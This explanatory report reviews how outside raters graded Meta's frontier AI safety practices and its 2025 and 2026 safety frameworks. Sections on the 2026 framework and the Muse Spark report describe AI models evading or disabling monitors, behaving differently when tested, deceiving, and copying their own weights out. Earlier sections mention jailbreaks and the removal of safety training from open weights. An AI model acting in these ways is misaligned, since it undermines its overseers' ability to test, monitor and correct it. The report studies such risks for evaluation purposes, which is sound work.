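# How AI safety evaluators and researchers have rated Meta as a frontier AI developer

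## What the ratings measure, and Meta's first results in 2023 and 2024

Meta, the parent company of Facebook, is a frontier AI developer, meaning it builds general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Since 2023, several outside groups have scored how well such companies manage the severe risks of their models. Those risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and people cannot stop or correct it. Meta has usually scored well below the leading companies. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute gave Meta an F in December 2024 and a D+ in July 2026 in its report card, the AI Safety Index.

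The early raters relied mainly on what companies had published or said in public, so a company that published little scored badly, whatever it did in private.

### Open weights and the Seoul promise

In 2023 and 2024, Meta released its Llama models with open weights, meaning it published the trained parameters. Anyone could run or alter the models, and nobody could undo the release. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models on servers they controlled and sold access. Meta's largest model in 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, was close to the leading models. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, it scored 1252 in November 2024, compared with 1300 for OpenAI's o1-preview and 1284 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

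Meta's decision to let people download Llama is a factor in nearly every rating of the company. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Meta gave up most of that control once people had downloaded Llama, and a user with modest skill could retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The raters also looked for a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results count as dangerous, and what it will then do. On 21 May 2024, Meta promised to write one when it and fifteen other organisations signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain how they would keep their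 models below them. If no safeguard could do that, they would not develop or deploy the model. The commitments were voluntary, and signatories were due to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

Meta met it by publishing a framework that month, and by March the evaluation group METR (2025) had listed twelve companies' policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observe that new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way to hold developers to account. All of the judgements below, however, predate Meta's framework.

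### Three judgements before the Index

In October 2023, days before the first international AI safety summit, the UK government published a list of 42 best practices for frontier developers. Six companies released their own safety policies the same day. In a rapid review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies with the list. Fifteen researchers gave each company two points for a practice it met, one for a practice it might meet and none for one it did not meet. Meta got 48% of the possible points, the lowest score of the six and an F on the reviewers' scale. Amazon got 58%, OpenAI 74%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, and Anthropic 82%.

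Meta did well on research into AI's risks but lost most of its points in two categories, securing model weights and preventing misuse. The score therefore partly reflected Meta's policy of releasing its weights openly. The government acknowledged in its own guidance that many methods of preventing misuse are unavailable to a company that does this, and that open access can help outsiders study safety. Whether the comparison is unfair depends on how dangerous the model is. The missing controls matter little for a weak model, but a rater should count their absence when a model could help someone build a weapon.

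In May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, Stein-Perlman, who had co-written the review, published *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Most of the post was about Google, but it ended with a round-up of the other companies. Meta had "nothing like an RSP", he wrote, referring to a "responsible scaling policy", Anthropic's term for a safety framework. He credited Meta with starting to test Llama 3 for dangerous capabilities, including help with chemical and biological weapons and with some cyberattacks, but he found no commitment about what Meta would do if the tests found such capabilities.

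The French nonprofit SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Its researchers scored each company from 0 to 5 after examining how it conducted red teaming (deliberate attempts to find a model's flaws), how it identified the harms its models might cause, and what it planned to do about them. *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that Anthropic scored highest with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta and the French company Mistral "very weak". Elon Musk's xAI came last with 0.

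SaferAI ran no attacks of its own on the models. Its founder, Siméon Campos, said xAI scored zero because it had published barely anything about risk management, and he hoped to raise the score once it did. A low score from SaferAI in 2024 could mean that a company had poor practices or that it had published little about them. Meta's score probably reflected both, since the company had publicly described its Llama 3 tests but had not tied them to any decision.

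### How the institute graded the companies

The Future of Life Institute published its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* on 11 December 2024. The index was broader than SaferAI's ratings, and its evidence is public, so readers can see how the grades were decided.

The institute picked six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Its staff chose 42 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the powers of the board of directors. Between 14 May and 27 November 2024, they collected evidence on each indicator and organized it by company in grading sheets that linked to the original sources. They also sent every company an 85-question survey. xAI and Zhipu answered it, Meta, Anthropic and Google DeepMind pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part.

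A panel of seven outside experts received the sheets and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, with a short justification. The institute roughly described what an A, B, C, D or F meant and told the panel to grade on that absolute scale, without ranking the companies against one another. Reviewers weighed the indicators as they saw fit, without a formula, and could add knowledge of their own. At least four of them graded every domain. The institute then converted the letters to the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0, and averaged them.

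Meta ranked last of the six companies. Anthropic received a C (2.13), Google DeepMind a D+ (1.55), OpenAI a D+ (1.32) and Zhipu a D (1.11). The table compares Meta's results with those of xAI, which ranked just above it.

| Domain | Meta's grade | Meta's score | xAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | 1.50 | 0 |
| Current harms | D | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| Safety frameworks | F | 0.35 | 0.35 |
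| Existential safety strategy | F | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Governance and accountability | D- | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Transparency and communication | F | 0 | 2.23 |
| Overall | F | 0.65 | 0.75 |

### The reviewers' reasons

Meta's best grade was for risk assessment. Before releasing Llama 3.1, it ran trials of uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. In one, 62 internal volunteers tried a hacking challenge first with only the internet and then with the model as well. In another, pairs of people with low or moderate skill had six hours to plan a chemical or biological attack, some with the model and some without, and specialists judged the plans. This was more than xAI or Zhipu could show. The reviewers objected that Meta had not tested whether its models could act autonomously, scheme against their developers or manipulate people. The institute's staff added in the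 grading sheet that Meta's descriptions of the trials did not mention first removing the model's safety training, as an attacker with access to open weights would.

Meta scored 1.18 on current harms and OpenAI 1.68, although the test results alone would hardly have separated them. Llama refused harmful requests slightly less often than GPT-4o on one benchmark (0.587 against 0.630), but it resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, far better on another, with 10 violations to GPT-4o's 67. The panel's main complaint was again that Meta releases its model weights, and it reasoned that good refusals count for little when anyone can remove them.

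The F for safety frameworks is the hardest of the six to defend. Meta had not published a framework, but the deadline it had accepted in Seoul was still two months away. On the institute's scale, a framework still in development earned a D, and a company with no plan to write one earned an F. The grading sheet described the missing frameworks as in development, but Meta, xAI and Zhipu all got 0.35 in this category. A plain D would have raised Meta's overall score to about 0.76.

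For existential safety strategy, the reviewers wanted a plan for keeping very advanced AI under human control. Meta had not published one, although it said it aimed to build artificial general intelligence, AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities. The closest it had was a July 2024 essay by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who argued that open models carry less risk of unintended catastrophe because many people can inspect them. This is a reasonable argument about accidents, but it is not research on control, and the panel found no such research at Meta. The reviewers did acknowledge that open release might help against another danger, the concentration of power in a few hands.

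On governance, they gave Meta credit for its red teaming and its public suite of cybersecurity tests. They weighed this against its ordinary for-profit structure, in which Zuckerberg held 61.1% of the votes, and reports that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military use in breach of Meta's terms.

Meta received a zero for transparency and communication even though it was in one sense the most transparent of the six companies. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, one of the institute's own indicators in this domain, scored developers on how much they disclosed about their models. Meta's Llama 2 earned 60 points out of 100, ahead of Anthropic (51), OpenAI (49) and Google (47). But the domain also covered lobbying and leaders' statements about catastrophic risk, and the grading scale defined an F as working to block safety regulation and disparaging concerns about such risk.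 Meta had lobbied against California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and had also lobbied to escape parts of the EU's AI Act. Its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, had called fears of existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future) "preposterously ridiculous". The reviewers cited the leadership's repeated dismissal of extreme risks as a major reason for the grade.

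### How much the F depends on

Meta's overall score of 0.65 was 0.05 below the cutoff for a D-, and xAI's was 0.05 above it. Meta's published domain grades of D+, D, F, F, D- and F convert to 1.3, 1.0, 0, 0, 0.7 and 0, which average only 0.50. This average is lower because each letter covers a range of scores but converts to the lowest score in that range. For example, 1.50 and 1.30 are both a D+, and anything below 0.7 is an F. The domain scores themselves average 0.67, slightly above the published 0.65, but both figures are an F.

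A margin of 0.05 is very small for this method. If one reviewer in a domain with four graders had marked Meta a full letter higher, its overall score would have risen by 0.04. The survey could have had a similar effect. The institute deducted a grade step, about a third of a point, from the transparency score of companies that did not engage with its questions, which lowers the overall score by roughly 0.05. It described the rule once as applying to companies that "chose not to engage" and once as applying to those that refused to return the survey, so it is unclear whether Meta, which sent references instead of answers, received the deduction.

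Meta ranked below xAI, in last place, only because of one domain, transparency and communication. Across the other five, Meta averages 0.80 and xAI 0.45. xAI earned a C in transparency and communication largely because Musk had warned of extreme risks for years and backed SB 1047, and because the company filled in the survey, in which it said it did not yet have a safety team. Meta was ahead of xAI on the evidence about what the companies did with their models, but it was still far behind the leaders. On the same five domains, OpenAI averages 1.41, Google DeepMind 1.64 and Anthropic 2.23. The evidence for that gap is much stronger than the evidence for Meta's F or its last place.

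### The raters' own commitments

None of these groups was neutral on the subject. The Future of Life Institute has worked since 2014 to steer technology away from what its announcement, *AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), calls "extreme large-scale risks". In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the largest AI models. Its president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, invited the seven panellists. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, leading AI researchers who are both outspoken about the technology's dangers, and David Krueger, whose work centres on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. The others were the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the governance researcher Jessica Newman, the computer scientist Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur, who founded a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation.

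The institute favoured academics and people from nonprofits to avoid financial ties to the companies. This helps, but it does not prevent raters from sharing the same convictions. SaferAI got most of its funding from the charity Founders Pledge and the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Bengio endorsed its ratings two months before he graded Meta for the Index. Agreement between SaferAI and the Index is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected raters would be.

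The raters' convictions about existential risk are most evident in the transparency domain, where a company whose leaders sincerely and scornfully dismissed that risk as fantasy was bound to do badly. Those convictions matter much less to the finding that Meta had not tested for autonomy or published a plan for controlling advanced AI, since anyone could check it. The 2023 comparison also used the British government's list of practices, and Meta came last there too.

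Meta did not reply to TIME's request for comment when the Index came out. Neither did the other five companies, including Anthropic, which had ranked first.

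## Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 and how critics and raters judged it

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework two months after the first AI Safety Index gave the company an F for safety frameworks. The document is dated 3 February (Meta, 2025), a week before the Paris summit, which was the deadline Meta had agreed to in Seoul. The first critics responded within days, and SaferAI later scored the framework alongside those of eleven other companies. The text supports most of the criticisms, though a few overlook parts of it.

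### How the framework works

Meta starts from six catastrophes it wants to prevent. Three involve computer crime: a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, the automated discovery and use of critical software flaws before defenders can patch them, and fraud large enough to cause widespread economic damage. The other three involve weapons: people with low or moderate skill obtaining known chemical and biological weapons of medium impact, experts obtaining high-impact biological weapons equivalent to known agents, and experts developing biological weapons with new capabilities.

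An outcome must meet four conditions to be on the list. Meta must be able to trace a causal path to it and simulate part of that path. The harm must be devastating and large in scale, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The outcome must also be new, meaning that nobody can already bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill.

Under each outcome, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are ways someone could use a model to bring about a specific catastrophe. In one, a small group with low or moderate skill learns enough to succeed at complex chemical and biological work. Meta gives examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need for this, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to summarise technical material for non-experts.

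Meta tests an early version of each model for these capabilities. If the model lacks them, training continues. If it has them, Meta investigates whether the model would enable the scenario, and may also run uplift studies like those it ran on Llama 3.1. Meta sets no numerical thresholds because it considers the science too immature. Instead, senior staff make the final judgement about which of three levels to assign the model.

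| Level | What Meta finds | Who has access | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards any threat scenario | Depends on the release | Releases the model |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to enable a scenario | A core research team | Withholds the model until the risk is Moderate |
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | A small number of experts | Stops development |

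Each scenario describes only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so when a model appears to enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and checks whether other obstacles would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds them to the framework as new scenarios and tests again, and the model's risk level can drop to High. Development can then resume, but Meta still cannot release the model. If it finds no other obstacles, development stops until Meta has adequate mitigations.

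Even harsh critics gave Meta credit for setting explicit conditions for a halt. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer singled out these conditions as the framework's good point, but like the other critics, they doubted that the conditions would have much effect in practice. Their essay appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, although the series represents only its authors' views.

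### When a model counts as Critical

In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy commended Meta for keeping its promise and for conceding that some models may be too dangerous to release. The Center, which wanted binding safety evaluations in the United States, also asked whether a model would still "uniquely" enable an attack if a rival model could enable the same one, or if a few human experts could design the weapon themselves.

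The framework's appendix answers most of this. A model is Critical if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model", so it is not Critical if a rival model would enable the same attack. This is the reading that worried the Center. The abilities of human experts matter less, because the scenarios specify how skilled the attackers are, and experts' abilities would count only in the scenarios about experts. A model that enabled a low-skilled group to carry out its scenario could still be Critical even if experts needed no help.

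The Center also objected that a model must have "all" of the enabling capabilities, so one that helped with a single important step would not meet the threshold. This is right about the Critical level, because Meta defines enabling capabilities as essential, and a model that lacks one cannot enable the scenario. But the High level requires only significant uplift on "key capabilities or tasks", so help with one task could be enough. Such a model might never be assessed for uplift, however, because Meta first tests for the full set of capabilities and is not obliged to run an uplift study on a model that lacks one of them.

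Meta's list of essential capabilities could also be wrong, because a model that lacked one of them might enable an attack another way. Collman and colleagues raise this problem with Google DeepMind's framework, which uses a similar idea. They point out that several different abilities might each be enough for someone to engineer a pathogen, including deep practical knowledge of biology and skill at long-term planning and delegation.

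### A worked example: one step, two models

Suppose a new Meta model gives low-skilled people real help with one of several difficult steps in a threat scenario, and a rival's model already on the market gives the same help.

The new model is not Critical under any interpretation, since the other steps remain difficult and attackers could use the rival's model anyway. Whether it is High or Moderate depends on the comparison group. The appendix defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have only existing resources, including "existing AI models". In *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post written when the document came out, Stein-Perlman, whose earlier round-up had found no framework at Meta, called this a loophole.

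| What the comparison group has | Measured uplift | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and the internet | Significant | High |
| The same, plus a rival model that helps just as freely | None | Moderate |
| The same, plus a rival model with working safeguards, while the test group uses Meta's model without any | Probably significant | High |
| No study, because the model lacks some enabling capabilities | Unknown | Moderate in effect |

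The appendix fits the second row best, and on that reading Meta could release the model's weights. The first row is closer to Meta's 2024 hacking trial of Llama 3.1, which compared using the model with using the internet alone. The framework as written therefore permits a more lenient test than one Meta had already run.

The third row matters most for a company that releases open weights, because its safeguards may not stay in place while its rivals' do. Stein-Perlman accounted for this by counting a rival model as equally dangerous only "given how it's deployed". Meta says it tests a model with the planned release in mind and with the tools an attacker might use, but it does not say whether the comparison group's AI models have their safeguards on.

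There is a reasonable case for comparing a model with its rivals. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model protects few people and deprives legitimate users of it. This argument is persuasive when the rival's model is also open, but much less so when the rival could still fix or withdraw it. Stelling and colleagues, the SaferAI researchers who scored the frameworks, add that one developer's lower standards lower the baseline for everyone else. They also cite the reply from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put a cautious company at a disadvantage to competitors that go ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses, but a mistake would be harder for Meta to correct if it had released the weights.

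### Loopholes in the commitments

Stein-Perlman thought Meta could easily avoid ever having to stop development. Under the framework, a model is Critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so the company could propose a narrower deployment or point to aggressive safeguards that would make the model safe but much less useful.

He found some substance in the framework. He took Meta to be mostly saying that it would not release the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and that it would make such a model fairly resistant to jailbreaks if it offered access through its own servers. This was a substantial concession for a company that had built its AI strategy on open release.

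He was less impressed by the details. The thresholds for the cyber outcomes seemed very high to him, and the scenario about software flaws supports this. It requires a model to find and exploit flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more on average, and to do so quickly or for far less than criminals charge. He also saw little promise in the listed mitigations, which are fine-tuning, filtering for misuse, blocking sanctioned users and certain countries, and releasing a model in stages. Filtering and blocking work only while Meta controls access. Fine-tuning remains in the weights when Meta releases them, but Collman and colleagues object that Meta largely fails to acknowledge how easily users can remove it.

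Meta promises protections against hacking and theft without qualification for a High model but, oddly, only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" for a Critical one. The technical limit is an honest admission that perfect security may be impossible. But the commercial limit lets Meta decide that protecting its most dangerous model is too expensive, and Meta does not explain in the framework how it would weigh that cost against the harm from a theft.

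The framework's governance section describes how staff plan, test and review a model before "a leadership team" approves the release or asks for more work. But the framework does not say who is on the team, and it gives nobody outside the team the power to overrule it. Meta can also remove an outcome from the list without anyone else's agreement if it determines that the outcome no longer meets the framework's conditions.

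### What the list leaves out

The Center for AI Policy correctly complained that the framework dealt only with misuse. All six outcomes involve people using a model to do harm, and none involves loss of control. The Center also said that Meta had neglected AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. That was only partly right, because the cyber scenarios include automated hacking and automated scams, though always with a person behind them. The framework's closest reference to a model working against its developers is a remark that deception could make test results unreliable.

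Meta treats automated AI research similarly. It says it will consider this ability when judging how much a model's capabilities might grow, but it does not count the ability as an outcome in its own right. A model that could speed up AI development would therefore not reach any threshold for that reason alone. Meta says it wants to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes and not spread its efforts across theoretical risks. That priority is defensible, but Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI uses very similar conditions and does track automated research. Meta does not say which condition the excluded risks fail to meet.

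Collman and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which Meta could not answer by adding outcomes to its list. Meta considers a danger only if it can trace how the harm would come about and simulate part of it, but failing to find such a path is weak evidence that none exists. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including risk from paths nobody has thought of, and argue that even a rough estimate gives outsiders more information than no estimate. They think disaster is the most likely result of building superintelligence, but their argument does not depend on this view, because they take the standard from industries such as oil and nuclear power, which assume they have missed some risks.

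The critics could have given Meta more credit for trying to find new threats. The framework promises regular threat-modelling exercises, with outside experts where relevant, and an extra one before Meta builds a model that may be well beyond the current frontier. It also says Meta may add entirely new kinds of risk. These measures help with later models, but they do not protect against a threat that the experts miss in the model under test. The critics are right that the framework is more careful about false alarms than about missed dangers. If a model appears to be Critical, Meta must investigate whether the catastrophe is possible, but a Moderate result does not trigger a comparable check.

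### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI gave the framework 22% in July 2025. MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) reported that this was up from 14% the year before. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, whose score had been double Meta's in the previous round.

SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable. In 2024, it assessed everything a company had published, including research papers and reports on individual models, whereas in 2025 it scored only the frameworks. Writing a framework helped Meta, but its eight-point rise also reflects the change of method.

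SaferAI later set out its full method in the paper by Stelling and colleagues, which gave Meta 21%. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta came fourth, behind Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%) and the Emirati company G42 (24%), whose framework SaferAI had helped to write. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have got only 51%, so Meta's fourth place was due more to the weakness of the field than to the strength of its own framework.

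The overall score is the average of four equally weighted parts.

| Part | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 22% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| Overall | 21% | 20% | 18% |

Meta did best on threat modelling, which is part of risk identification. It scored 41%, the highest of the twelve and ahead of xAI's 31%, because it published a scenario for every outcome and described how it develops them with experts. It lost points because it gave few details of the steps in each scenario and had no independent review of the finished models. The list of outcomes also helped in risk analysis, where the researchers treated it as a description of the harm Meta would not accept. Meta's promise to halt development earned 50%, which tied for the highest score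 on that criterion, although the researchers noted that the promise depends on a model "uniquely" enabling a threat.

SaferAI gave only Google DeepMind, Magic and Cohere lower governance scores than Meta. Meta received 75% for explaining how it decides whether to release a model. It got nothing for an executive in charge of risk, internal audit, board oversight or protection for employees who raise concerns, because the framework mentions none of them. Meta may have some of these arrangements, but SaferAI looked only at the framework.

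The researchers acknowledge that their method can underrate a company with good practices it has not written down, and overrate one that breaks its promises. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised. They score whether a framework contains a commitment without judging its quality, so a company can earn points for a threshold that is far too high. This applies to Meta, because critics objected most to its thresholds. The researchers also accept that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

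Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind is too small to mean much under such a method. If Meta had scored 25% instead of 50% for its promise to halt development, its overall score before rounding would have fallen by more than half a point. One or two such changes would make the companies' scores equal.

### Why AI Lab Watch disagreed

AI Lab Watch (2025) reached a very different result. Its scorecard of 13 July 2025 gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21%, or 20% in the version that SaferAI cites. Stein-Perlman runs the site and, according to *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, collected actions that AI companies should take and judged the companies by them. The scorecard is therefore not independent of his criticism of the framework.

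Risk assessment carries the most weight, at 27%, and mainly covers whether companies test their models for dangerous capabilities. Meta got 1% and Google DeepMind 29%. The next largest category is preventing models from scheming against their developers, where Meta got 2% and Google DeepMind 8%. Meta scored zero for preventing misuse, preparing for extreme security threats, sharing information about risks, and planning. Its only respectable score was 28% for supporting safety research, compared with 56% for Google DeepMind. Research made up about 85% of Meta's total, and without it Meta would have scored less than 1% overall.

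Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the two groups measuring different things. Meta had written more explicit commitments on threat modelling and on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind often said only that it "may" do something. AI Lab Watch gave credit for research and testing that appear in neither framework. Google DeepMind similarly told TIME that SaferAI's report did not account for all of the company's safety efforts.

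The Future of Life Institute's grades support this explanation, because its index covers both commitments and conduct. In July 2025, the institute gave Meta and Google DeepMind each a D+ for their safety frameworks but put Google DeepMind ahead in all five other domains. A year later, the framework grades were a C- for Meta and a C for Google DeepMind. SaferAI's result is thus good evidence that Meta's written commitments were about as strong as Google DeepMind's in 2025, but it does not show that the two companies managed risk equally well.

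## Meta's grades as a company, July 2025 to late 2026

Meta's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rose from a D in July 2025 to a D+ a year later. In between, Meta rewrote its safety framework and published a detailed safety report on Muse Spark, a new flagship model. The reviewers gave it some credit for both, but Meta moved up the ranking only because other companies fell.

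| Edition | Grade | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F | 0.65 | Sixth of six |
| July 2025 | D | 1.06 | Fifth of seven |
| December 2025 | D | 1.10 | Sixth of eight |
| July 2026 | D+ | 1.32 | Fourth of nine |

The minimum score for a D+ is 1.30, and Meta scored 1.32. In July 2026 it overtook two companies, including xAI, which fell from fourth place to seventh. The Chinese developer Z.ai, listed in 2024 as Zhipu AI, came fifth with 0.88, so Meta would have come fourth even with its score from a year earlier.

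The last two editions are fairly comparable. The institute kept 35 indicators, added two and left the panel largely unchanged. Reviewers still graded against an absolute scale, so adding companies should affect Meta's rank but not its score. If four reviewers graded each domain, the minimum in 2024, a gain of 0.22 is equivalent to about five individual domain grades each rising by a full letter. That is more than one generous reviewer could have produced, though one could have produced the 0.04 gain between July and December 2025.

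Comparisons with 2024 are less exact because the first edition used 42 indicators and the latest used 37, and only four of the first edition's seven panellists were still grading in 2026. Meta also returned the institute's survey in 2026, whereas in 2024 it had only pointed to published material. Meta's domain grades changed as follows.

| Domain | December 2024 | July 2026 | Best company in July 2026 |
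|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | D+ | C+ |
| Current harms | D | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | F | C- | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D- | D+ | B |
| Information sharing | F | D+ | B+ |

### The framework of April 2026

On 7 April 2026, Meta replaced the framework that critics had criticized the year before with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which meets several of their objections. The old framework dealt only with misuse. The new one adds loss of control as a third area of risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It also covers more models. The old rules applied only to models that exceeded the most advanced ones available, while the new framework includes any model trained with at least 10^26 operations and any that is likely to match an earlier Meta model that was dangerous without safeguards.

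For loss of control, Meta tracks two ways its means of control could fail, rather than trying to list the catastrophes that might follow. In the first, Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment, either because AI research has sped up beyond its ability to test or because models behave differently when tested. In the second, it can no longer monitor a model in use, because the model disables or evades the monitors. The 2025 framework set no threshold for automated AI research, which Meta now treats as a possible cause of the first failure.

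Testing has two stages. Meta first checks for fairly simple abilities, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or carrying out a second, conflicting task alongside the one it was given. A model that passes any of these checks goes on to harder tests of whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer, or identify a monitoring system and evade it undetected. If Meta cannot rule out undetected evasion with reasonable confidence, it treats the model as capable of it. Meta also considers how inclined the model is to misbehave, and gives as an example a minimum score of 40% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure.

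This is a real improvement, but it leaves a large gap. The framework sets no thresholds for a model copying its own weights out of the company or acquiring money and computing power for itself. Meta lists these as "emerging" concerns, so a model's escape from Meta's control would still not trigger action under the framework.

### Whether Meta weakened its promise to pause

The reviewers also accused Meta of having "backslided on pause commitments". Meta did weaken the wording of these commitments. According to its change log, it changed the measure for a Critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the one for a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

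| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model is High if | It gives significant uplift, but not enough to enable a threat scenario | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a threat scenario |
| Meta then | Withholds it until the risk is Moderate | Deploys it only with safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate |
| A model is Critical if | It would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | The same applies, or continuing to develop it could substantially contribute to a scenario |
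| Meta then | Stops development | Continues only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| Who decides | An unnamed leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |

For High models the change is mostly one of tone, since both versions permit release once safeguards have brought the risk down to Moderate.

The change for Critical models matters more. The old framework required a halt only until Meta had adequate mitigations. In the new framework's main text, Meta says it will continue development only if it has finished its risk assessments and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to Moderate. This amounts to a pause for any model that fails the condition. Meta has also lowered the bar for calling a model Critical. A model now qualifies if continued development could make it a "material factor" in a threat scenario, even if the scenario could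 happen without it.

Other parts of the new framework are weaker. The summary table requires only "acceptable levels" of risk, which Meta does not define, and the main text and the table could lead to different decisions. Under the 2025 framework, staff were to pause as soon as a model appeared to enable a scenario, while they checked for other obstacles. The new framework calls for a threat-modelling exercise at that point and does not mention a pause. Meta has also replaced the rule that only a small number of experts may have access to a Critical model with unspecified "heightened access controls".

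Meta therefore weakened the commitment, as the reviewers say, but did not abandon it. One reviewer in the Index also objected that "all the developers" excuse themselves from strict rules when competitors do not follow similar ones, but Meta's framework has no such clause. The change from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" even makes it harder for Meta to excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Meta can still do so to some extent, because it defines uplift by comparison with people who have "existing AI models".

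### The Muse Spark report

Meta applied the new levels in its safety report on Muse Spark. It rated the model without safeguards High for chemical and biological risk, because it could not rule out that the model would substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta judged that its safeguards reduced this risk to Moderate or lower. It rated the cyber risk Moderate and the risk of loss of control Moderate or lower, reasoning that the model could not yet do the sustained, creative work needed to speed up AI development beyond Meta's ability to evaluate it.

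Meta tested Muse Spark much more broadly than Llama 3.1. It tested a version trained not to refuse requests, a step the institute's staff had found missing from Meta's descriptions of the Llama trials. It also gave the model software tools and up to 30 attempts at each hacking challenge. But it ran some of the most sensitive biological tests without external tools, so those results may understate what the model can do. This matters less because Meta had already rated the model High and applied safeguards.

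Among the outside testers, Apollo Research looked for deception and signs that the model had detected it was being tested, Irregular tested its hacking abilities, and SecureBio and three other groups worked on biological risks. Meta told the institute that the outside testing finished before broad internal use of the model began. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after broad internal use of that model had begun.

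Meta did not say whether these testers had financial or commercial ties to it, or whether they could publish freely. This is a particular concern for Scale AI, which Meta has backed financially and which tested the model's resistance to harmful requests. Meta's report also included no test of whether the model could manipulate people and no human uplift trial, although Meta had run uplift trials on Llama 3.1. None of the nine companies ran an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed, and none had independent experts review its evaluations.

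Meta's D+ for risk assessment looks harsh by the institute's own scale. The institute gives a D for "fragmented assessments" with no external review, and a C for partial assessments with little external input. Muse Spark's testing seems closer to the description of a C. Google DeepMind got a C+ with similar gaps, although it tested for manipulation and described its arrangements with outside testers in more detail.

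The panel was too generous about Meta's bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. The Index commends Meta because the bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the Future of Life Institute's own grading sheet describes a programme restricted to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data, with rewards of up to $30,000. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, paid people specifically for getting their models to answer dangerous biological questions.

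### Thresholds, audits and the board

Meta's C- for its safety framework was its best grade and the fourth highest in that domain. Reviewers praised its "strong threat modeling", as SaferAI had in 2025. The two judgements are not independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain, though its own panel decided the grades.

The reviewers also complained that Meta left its "thresholds undisclosed". This is true of the chemical and biological section, which gives no level of performance at which a model becomes High, but it is not true in general. For cybersecurity, a model becomes provisionally High if it solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, and Meta will not deploy it without first running harder tests. Below that threshold, it stays at Moderate. The loss-of-control section also gives some numbers.

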